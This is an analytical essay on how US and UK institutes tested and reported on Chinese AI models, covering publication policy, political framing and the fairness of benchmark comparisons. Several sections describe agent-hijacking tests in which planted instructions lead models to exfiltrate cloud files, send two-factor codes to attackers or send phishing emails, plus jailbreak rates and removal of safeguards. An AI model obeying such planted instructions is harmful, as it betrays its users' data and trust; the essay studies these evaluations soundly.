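An overall verdict gives a security manager a rough deadline, but scores for each kind of attack help show who is at risk. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program on any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, but it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The owner of a small, badly defended network therefore has more reason to worry about the model than the verdict "behind" suggests. None of the arguments for publishing results requires publishing a working exploit, which would save an attacker effort even if he already had the model.

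The case for publishing only a rival's results is weak. Defenders preparing for the next open-weight model need to know what the best closed model can do now, and buyers choosing between American and Chinese products need results for both. CAISI accepts this to some extent. Its GLM-5.2 report included Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score of 57.2%, along with scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but as comparisons in a report about a Chinese model.

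CAISI may have a practical reason to treat American companies more gently. These companies give it access voluntarily and can stop cooperating if they dislike the published results, whereas Moonshot cannot stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. But UK AISI has published detailed cyber results for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under its own name, so the risk to cooperation seems manageable. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation also pointed to government work on a possible "vulnerability patch wave", a surge of security fixes.

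### Whether a private warning would have been enough

The usual alternative to publication is to tell the developer privately and wait. This is useful mainly if the weights have not yet been released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. By then, a private warning to Z.ai would not have reached the people running downloaded copies, whom neither CAISI nor Z.ai could fully identify.

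Kimi K3 is the harder case because Moonshot had not yet released the weights when UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July. Moonshot released them on 27 July, its deadline, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026). Neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the Kimi K3 assessment mentions warning the developer, though the testers may have done so.

A developer can act before it releases a model's weights. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders a little time, but Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques got around the model's safeguards, according to The Straits Times. The House committee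 estimated that removing them would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

A private warning to a Chinese developer may not stay private either, because Chinese rules govern how companies disclose software vulnerabilities. Colville reports that Z.ai took down a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future ones through state databases. A warning that included a working attack might therefore reach the Chinese government. A warning that said only that the model helps with exploit development would carry much less risk.

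For Kimi K3, the two institutes could have sent Moonshot their findings on 23 July and published on the 27th. Defenders would have lost four days of warning, but attackers could not yet have downloaded the model. Moonshot could have used the time to delay the release or point out errors in a preliminary test. It might well have ignored the message, but trying would have done very little harm. Once the weights were out, waiting longer would mostly have kept the finding from the people who needed to prepare.

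## The view that published evaluations serve competition between states

Some people see these reports as partly trade promotion and political messaging, though those arguing over whether to publish the findings usually treat them as safety work. On this view, an American agency tests Chinese companies' products and finds them worse or more dangerous than American ones, and a cabinet secretary then warns customers against using them. Someone can hold this view and still accept every score in the reports, because the objection is to who picks the models, who writes the headline and who benefits.

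### How the Commerce Department presented the first report

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the September 2025 report on DeepSeek. In CAISI's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI." He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." His warning would also apply to French or Canadian models, but the only foreign models tested were DeepSeek's.

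Lutnick repeated the message on X, adding that letting "our adversaries" control AI posed serious security risks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, that same week. DeepSeek was therefore already replacing the models that Lutnick said American AI dominated.

One heading in the press release read "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models." The figure beneath it compared DeepSeek's best model with one American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. The figure may well be right, but one American model is weak support for such a general heading.

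The tone matched CAISI's official purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and referred to both economic and national security. The DeepSeek press release described CAISI as a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI."

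CAISI also paraphrased its instructions loosely. It said the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC. A letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna 2026) quotes more of the sentence, which tells CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" and "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship." So this instruction is about propaganda, and the cyber tests fall under CAISI's other duties, such as assessing the capabilities of adversary systems.

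Many American readers treated the report as a measure of who was winning a competition. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a "head-to-head matchup" that the United States appeared to be winning "for now". Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

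### Which models get a public report

The choice of models matters more than Lutnick's wording. CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers, and the results mostly stay private, whereas it publishes reports that name the Chinese models it tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

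The agreements explain part of this difference, but not the treatment of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI cannot recall it, so the main argument for publishing applies to it as much as to DeepSeek's models. CAISI tested it for the 2025 report, but only for comparison with DeepSeek's models.

Chinese testers also spare their country's companies public criticism. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. It has found high safety and security risks in Chinese models but has mostly anonymised the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

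In his letter of 13 August 2026, Khanna raised a more serious possibility, citing press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments and had removed documentation about its testing agreements. CAISI had also lost two leaders in four months. Collin Burns lost the top job four days after starting in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify these actions. He did not say whose models the blocked assessments covered, so the blocking is weak evidence that officials protected American companies. But if the press reports are right, the published evaluations could be accurate individually and still misleading as a whole, because readers see only the ones that officials allow.

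Khanna, a Democrat, also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and he wanted the tests back. The last scores CAISI had published were for Kimi K2 Thinking. Without these results, the later reports looked less like political messaging.

### The plainer reports of 2026

The 2025 press release had "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" in its title. CAISI's May 2026 report was titled "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro" and included no statement from Lutnick. Some of this difference comes from comparing a press release with technical summaries, but the findings also became more mixed.

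CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar performance and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI put this among its key findings, although it had listed cost as one of DeepSeek's weaknesses seven months earlier.

In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which would put a Chinese company ahead of every American developer of open-weight models. It also found the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but this does not show that GLM-5.2 is as robust as American models.

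The competition still shows in the order of the testers' findings. In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI first listed the model's performance as "significantly below" the leading models, and only later reported that its safeguards allowed exploit development. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argued in June that governments should judge risk by what Chinese systems can do, "not just how far behind they are." But CNAS (2026) still wants reports only on Chinese systems, within 72 hours of their release.

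The same think tank wrote that "DeepSeek-based agents" are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had measured that average in 2025 for one model, R1-0528, and DeepSeek had released several others by the time the think tank cited the figure.

### Politics can use a strong result or a weak one

CAISI would have had little reason to publish DeepSeek's cost advantage if the reports were simply propaganda. But American politicians can use good news about Chinese models too, which weakens this defence. On 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, used the model's strength to argue against regulation. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

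The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the same habit more broadly in *On Kimi K3*, writing that some people talk up Chinese models because they favour open models, want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail, or hope to defeat AI regulation. The joint report published six days after Sacks's comment did little to support their case, since it rated Kimi K3 well behind in cyber ability.

So the political usefulness of a finding is poor evidence that it was produced for political reasons. In a letter to Lutnick on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton proposed banning government contractors from using Chinese models, partly because a ban would send an "unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives." That is trade promotion, yet none of the letter's footnotes cites a CAISI report (Cotton, 2026). He relied on news articles, a congressional commission and a consultancy's study of code quality. CAISI's reports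 may help such campaigns but are not necessary for them.

Some of CAISI's supporters defend it in the same terms its critics use. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" and cited the DeepSeek report (Budd, 2026). To an outsider, his praise supports the critics' view.

### What Chinese officials said

Searches in English and Chinese found no official reply to either of CAISI's DeepSeek reports. It is less clear whether officials or the developers replied to the reports on Moonshot's and Z.ai's models. The best-known Chinese statements are replies to other American accusations.

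Several of these statements came before the first report. In February 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about DeepSeek, said that China opposed "drawing ideological lines" and overstretching the concept of national security, the Global Times reported. In June, the Defence Ministry called a claim that DeepSeek was aiding the Chinese military "slander and smear" (Jiang 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

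After Kimi K3's release, the dispute was mainly about distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. American officials accused Moonshot of doing this with American models and talked of sanctions. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising technology" and stigmatising Chinese companies. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET called this Beijing's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot.

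The pattern continued in September, when three American security agencies published an advisory on distillation. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations and smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The ministry's complaint about politicised technology would also apply to CAISI's reports, but the ministry was responding to a threat of sanctions. CAISI's reports carry no penalty, which may be why Beijing has said less about them.

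State media preferred a more positive message. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country." An editorial column in the People's Daily repeated the line. Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar, made a more specific criticism, writing in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that talk of safety was "increasingly fused with national security considerations."

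### Whether the motive spoils the measurement

Defenders of the reports can reply that a sponsor's motive does not make a measurement wrong. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, and regulators use the results because the companies must disclose how they ran the trials. CAISI published its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro along with the statistical model, the weights and the computing budgets. It also said it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not picked them for their results. Anyone who thinks the tests favour American models can check these details for flaws.

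Outside estimates agree with CAISI that Chinese models are behind. Before the joint report, Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. There is more disagreement about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda," and contrasted CAISI's widening gap with the fairly steady one in an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The choice of benchmarks can produce such a difference without anyone acting in bad faith.

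The comparison with drug trials also shows the weak point in the defence. Medical researchers learned to worry about trials that companies ran but never published, because honest positive results can mislead when other results are missing. CAISI's commitment to its benchmarks protects against selection within a report but not between reports, where the critics have their best evidence.

### Other ways to organise the testing

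One remedy is to produce the same kind of report on every country's models. UK AISI, which has published detailed cyber results for named American models, comes closest. CAISI has done similar work with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, analysing a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. This result gives readers a different impression from "12 times more likely" because it shows that nobody has solved the problem.

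Equal treatment could lead American companies to stop cooperating with CAISI. The testers would also have to wait to publish a weakness in a closed model until the developer fixed it or a deadline passed.

Joint testing by several states makes it harder for one government to control how the results are presented. The Kimi K3 report is a partial example. UK AISI contributed its simulated corporate network, but the charts are credited to CAISI/NIST and still compare American models with Chinese ones. UK AISI's own study that month compared open models with closed ones instead. Britain is also a close American ally whose institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so sceptics in China or Indonesia have little reason to see it as a check on the US government.

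The international network of testing institutes includes Kenya and France, and a report they had helped to write would be harder to dismiss. It would also take longer, and each extra partner could leak private test questions. The results would be most credible to Chinese developers if China took part. China has its own AI safety institute, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has studied. Joint work could start with public benchmarks and publicly known hijacking attacks, which reveal no secrets, and leave out the biology tests.

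A neutral international body might be better still, but the obvious candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is not neutral. China launched it on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi presiding. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter by Colville, describes the conference that followed as a "shopfront" for Chinese products and governance ideas. The organization's reports on Claude or GPT would meet the same suspicion in Washington that CAISI's reports meet elsewhere.

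Private evaluators are independent of governments but not always more careful. The Los Angeles Times reported that the co-founder of Arena, a company that ranks models, said Kimi K3 marked a moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones. His evidence was a ranking for front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Less than a week later, UK AISI and CAISI found the model far behind on cyber tasks. Both results can be right, but his claim was at least as sweeping as Lutnick's.

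CAISI could answer much of the criticism without waiting for any of these arrangements. It could announce in advance that it will publish a report on every open-weight model above a stated level of ability, whichever country it comes from. The rule would cover strong American open-weight models, and if officials blocked a report, outsiders would notice it was missing.

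## Are the comparisons fair? The 2025 DeepSeek and Kimi K2 reports

Even with a rule for which models get a report, the tests in each report could still be unfair. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is the best one to check, because it covered more subjects than any later report and people still quote its figures. CAISI's shorter December report on Kimi K2 Thinking reused many of the same tests.

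### How CAISI set up the DeepSeek tests

CAISI tested three models DeepSeek released in 2025: R1, the updated R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered subjects such as security and political content.

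According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs, the online services through which customers send requests. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. CAISI must have tested the other three through a hosted service, which may filter requests, while its copy of R1 ran without any such filters.

This difference can help or hurt the American models, because filters make a closed model look safer on a jailbreak test than its training alone would but can lower its score on a cyber test. The Kimi K3 testers switched the filters off for that reason, but CAISI does not say in its DeepSeek summary whether it did the same.

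Hosting also affects speed. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek's models took 1.7 seconds to respond on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, and could handle only 64,000 tokens of text at a time. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the machines and can limit how much text it accepts, so these figures partly reflect the setup CAISI tested.

Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates", but CAISI called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not mean recommending or endorsing it, according to MeriTalk. CAISI also used different comparison models for different claims.

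| Claim | DeepSeek's side | American side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1, its best model | The best American model | The American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | V3.1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528, its most secure model | "Frontier" models | DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely to obey the attacker |
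| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 | "Reference" models | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
| Party narratives | DeepSeek's models | "Reference" models | Four times as many |
| Adoption | DeepSeek's downloads | None | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

CAISI favored DeepSeek by choosing its most secure model for the two security tests. But CAISI's summary does not identify the American "frontier" and "reference" models, so readers cannot tell how much gpt-oss, the only American model with open weights, contributed to those results.

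### Performance against closed and open American models

CAISI's headline figure, "over 20% more tasks," is relative. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model must fix real bugs, V3.1 solved 54.8% of the tasks and Opus 4 solved 66.7%. Opus 4 led by 12 percentage points, so it solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. GPT-5 solved 84% more, so the headline understated the cyber gap.

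In its later Kimi K2 Thinking report, CAISI printed scores on eight benchmarks for all the main models, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
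| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The "best American model" was OpenAI's GPT-5 on some tests and Opus 4 on others. Choosing the best model separately for each test favours the side with more entrants, but it didn't change which side led here, because GPT-5 alone beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests. V3.1 did beat Opus 4 on the science questions and both mathematics contests.

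V3.1 looks much better when compared with gpt-oss. It scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks, including software engineering by 12 points, and lower on the two cyber benchmarks. A hospital that had to keep patient data on its own machines could not use GPT-5, so its choice in September 2025 was between models like V3.1 and gpt-oss. On these scores, V3.1 was the stronger general tool. The headline "DeepSeek performance lags behind the best U.S. reference models" was accurate but of little help to that hospital.

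Among the open-weight models that CAISI compared in September 2025, the American model gpt-oss scored highest on both cyber tests. Judging by those tests, someone who wanted a free model for breaking into computers would have done better with gpt-oss than with DeepSeek V3.1, which complicates CAISI's warnings about misuse.

The software-engineering scores that developers published tended to be higher than CAISI's, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI attributed the gap to chance and to differences in agent software, token budget and tools. Such gaps can arise without either tester cheating.

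### Cost

A model's list price is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a job. Developers charge by the token, so a model with half the price per token costs 50% more if it uses three times as many tokens. CAISI therefore compared the total cost of running its 13 performance benchmarks, and TechRepublic reported that the total included retries and calls to other software.

CAISI matched V3.1 with GPT-5 mini because the two performed at a similar level, and GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average. The pairing was reasonable for a buyer who can use either model, since that buyer needs only one cheaper alternative of similar quality. Daily Security Review noted that CAISI acknowledged the pairing's limits.

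CAISI's claim was about the cost of similar performance, but the blogger Hartford objected that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)." A better objection is that the result may depend on the setup. TechRepublic attributed some of V3.1's extra cost to its limits on speed and text length, which forced it to make additional passes. If CAISI's setup caused any of those limits, a buyer with a better setup would pay less. CAISI's summary also didn't include a cost comparison for gpt-oss, the obvious alternative for someone who wants to run a model privately.

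The finding also aged quickly, since the cost comparison that CAISI published in May 2026 mostly favoured DeepSeek.

### Adoption

In the press release's opening summary, CAISI said DeepSeek lagged American models in adoption, but its finding on adoption was about growth. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low.

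Other figures are mixed. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. But CAISI later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. If CAISI's figures are right, people downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often as R1 in the month after each came out.

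Downloads and queries measure different things. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download it every night without anyone using it. Neither count supports a simple statement about which country's open models people use more.

### What "12 times more likely" means

CAISI had described its hijacking tests in an earlier post on AgentDojo, a public framework with four simulated environments. CAISI added harder attacks, such as an instruction to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Another was an instruction to email everyone the user was due to meet, with a link that was presented as meeting notes but could belong to the attacker.

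The average ratio of 12 for R1-0528's agents is consistent with very different failure rates. The DeepSeek model could fail 96% of the time against 8% for the American models, or 12% against 1%. A company could perhaps accept a 12% failure rate for low-risk work, but hardly 96%.

Some rates for single attacks show how sensitive such ratios are to small changes in a low American rate. In one test, agents built on R1 tried to send the attacker the user's one-time two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, TechRepublic reported. The American rate was 4%, so R1 was about nine times as likely to fail. If the American rate had been 2%, the ratio would have doubled to more than 18, although the gap would have grown by only two percentage points. In another test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review. That ratio cannot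 be calculated because the American rate is zero.

The number of attacks also matters. Suppose each planted instruction has the same chance of working as in the two-factor test, and the attempts are independent.

| Planted instructions read | R1 hijacked at least once | American model hijacked at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 9 |
| 5 | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 56% | 1.8 |

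Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. But the arithmetic still shows that "12 times" does not mean the American model is safe. An agent that reads email from strangers all day will face many attacks, and CAISI's 2026 analysis of a public hijacking competition found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models.

Despite these doubts, a narrower version of the finding holds. R1 and V3.1 failed at rates of 37% and 48% on attacks that American models almost always resisted, and choosing a different statistic would not eliminate gaps that large. American providers may have had filters that catch planted instructions, which would make DeepSeek's training look worse by comparison. But a company that buys access to a closed model also gets those filters, so counting them is fair when comparing products. The finding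 does not extend to Chinese models in general, because GLM-5.2 later resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried on it.

### Jailbreaks and the missing filters

CAISI's summary gives 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American models, while TechRepublic gave ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. TechRepublic said the answers included phishing and malware steps. The ranges fit CAISI's summary if DeepSeek's other models did slightly worse than R1-0528.

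Filters could explain more of this gap than of the hijacking one, because an openly malicious request is easier to block than an instruction hidden in an email. The gpt-oss result would show whether filters or training made the difference, because CAISI could run that model without a provider's filters, as it ran R1. If gpt-oss was among the models that answered 5 to 12% of the requests, then training alone can make a model resist a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek had done less of that training. Otherwise, some of the gap between 94% and 8% may come from filters.

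Hartford believes that gpt-oss would have done badly. He calls its larger version, gpt-oss-120b, "hilariously easy to jailbreak," but gives no success rate. He also complains that CAISI didn't test older American models, a comparison that would have shown whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or merely a generation behind. CAISI seems to have accepted the general idea later, since its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, published by NIST, lists comparison with historical frontier models from both countries among its aims.

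An independent test supports CAISI's finding on R1. Cisco, the network-equipment company, ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. R1 failed on all 50, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI's o1 failed on 26%, and the other models failed on between 36% and 96%, so the weakest of them resisted only two prompts.

R1 was the worst model in Cisco's test, but some of the others were closer to it than to o1, which makes a simple division between DeepSeek and everyone else less convincing. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened its safety, and Hartford says that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. Neither tested that explanation.

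A determined attacker can strip the refusals out of any open-weight model, so CAISI's 94% figure matters mostly to companies that offer DeepSeek's model to the public. It is a good reason for them to add their own filters.

### Who decides which narratives are false

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, Daily Security Review reported. CAISI asked the questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, and counted how often the answers repeated Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

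The ratio depends heavily on language. V3.1 agreed with the misleading narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic. That is about twice the American rate in English and four to six times the rate in Chinese. Despite the "four times as many" figure, an English-speaking user who asked V3.1 about China would rarely have met one of these narratives.

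Somebody also had to decide which narratives were misleading. CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic and government partners, but CAISI's summary doesn't identify who wrote this one. Some party claims concern facts that historians can check, such as how many people died in a particular event, but others are positions in a dispute, which are hard to score. For example, in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) counted "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims that Chinese models repeated. Taiwan governs itself, but governments disagree over whether China has sovereignty over it. A fairer test would mark a model down for presenting either answer as undisputed.

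The same audit found that the five Chinese models failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard tested ten Western models on only two of the ten claims, and that nearly all of the models contradicted both. All five Chinese models gave Beijing's account of a disputed reef in the South China Sea and ignored the Philippine position. That omission is a better example of bias than the sentence about Taiwan, because a reader would not learn that anyone disagreed.

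CAISI measured agreement with the Chinese party line but had no matching list of American official claims. *America's AI Action Plan* asked for exactly this test, but the result can only show whether a model leans towards Beijing, not whether it leans towards Washington. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a different method to compare R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The study turned Chinese-language news articles into open questions, removed names, dates and places, and asked them in English and in two forms of written Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers, and a person checked some of the ratings. These questions give a model fewer cues that politics is involved, but an OpenAI model still did most of the judging in a comparison that included another OpenAI model.

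The question format changes the rates greatly. In another audit, NewsGuard tested DeepSeek and ten other chatbots, most of them American, on ten provably false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, while the rate for American models in CAISI's test was 2 to 3%. NewsGuard tested for specific falsehoods and used the chatbots as people normally do, with their own information sources, whereas CAISI asked broader questions. Neither rate measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter propaganda.

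The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to research reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). NewsGuard attributes the difference between languages to the heavy influence of state-sponsored material on Mandarin-language websites. Some of V3.1's 12% may therefore come from writing that every developer collects, and Hartford makes a similar point about Chinese training data.

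But Chinese models seem to absorb more than that. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded "information guidance", the party's term for shaping public opinion. CAISI likewise found party narratives when it ran the weights itself. Because several testers using different methods found the same tilt in Chinese models, CAISI's finding of a difference is sound, but its factor of four is specific to these 190 questions and to CAISI's list of narratives.

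### The Kimi K2 Thinking report

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month on the eight benchmarks in the table above. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but judged the progress since V3.1 modest. Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each mathematics contest, but no higher on Cybench, where it also trailed gpt-oss.

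Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2 Thinking second in the world, behind GPT-5, two days after its release, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI emphasised that it was behind even older American models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, on cyber and software tasks. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a plain average of CAISI's eight scores gives GPT-5 81%, Opus 4 73% and Kimi K2 Thinking 73%. Kimi K2 Thinking matched Opus 4 overall by doing better on science and mathematics and worse on cyber and software. CAISI's emphasis is more useful to a reader who cares about hacking, while the average is more useful to a university choosing a model for physics homework.

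For the Kimi K2 report, CAISI expanded the political test with more questions, more narratives to look for and two more languages, Spanish and Arabic. It called the result a "CCP alignment score" and warned readers not to compare the scores with those in the DeepSeek report. This was also a more careful name. An answer can align with a talking point whether or not the point is false, so CAISI no longer had to call every point inaccurate to count it.

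Kimi K2 Thinking scored 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It scored 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Asking in Chinese rather than English nearly quadrupled its score. That difference is about as large as the widely reported September gap between DeepSeek and the American models, though the two tests used different questions.

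CAISI's chart of these scores included GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not gpt-oss. The report also had no hijacking, jailbreak or cost results. Companies that had read in September that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack could not learn from it whether Moonshot's were any better.

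## How far behind the American models are the Chinese ones?

CAISI estimated in its report of 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and later estimates for Chinese or open-weight models ranged from three to nine months. These estimates all measure capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that performs as well. But the testers chose different tasks, matched the models to different predecessors and sometimes started counting from different dates.

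### How CAISI turns scores into one number

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It counted two of them as held out, meaning developers could not have trained on them. One was PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line tools. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles. A limited number of outsiders may have seen that part.

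Averaging nine percentages would be a crude way to combine the results. Models from different years have taken different tests, and ten extra points on an easy test are worth less than ten on a hard one. CAISI instead borrowed Item Response Theory (IRT), which examiners use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The models are the students and the individual tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

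p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.7.

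CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

The published scores use a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of ±28 points, so the true factor could be from about 11 to 18.

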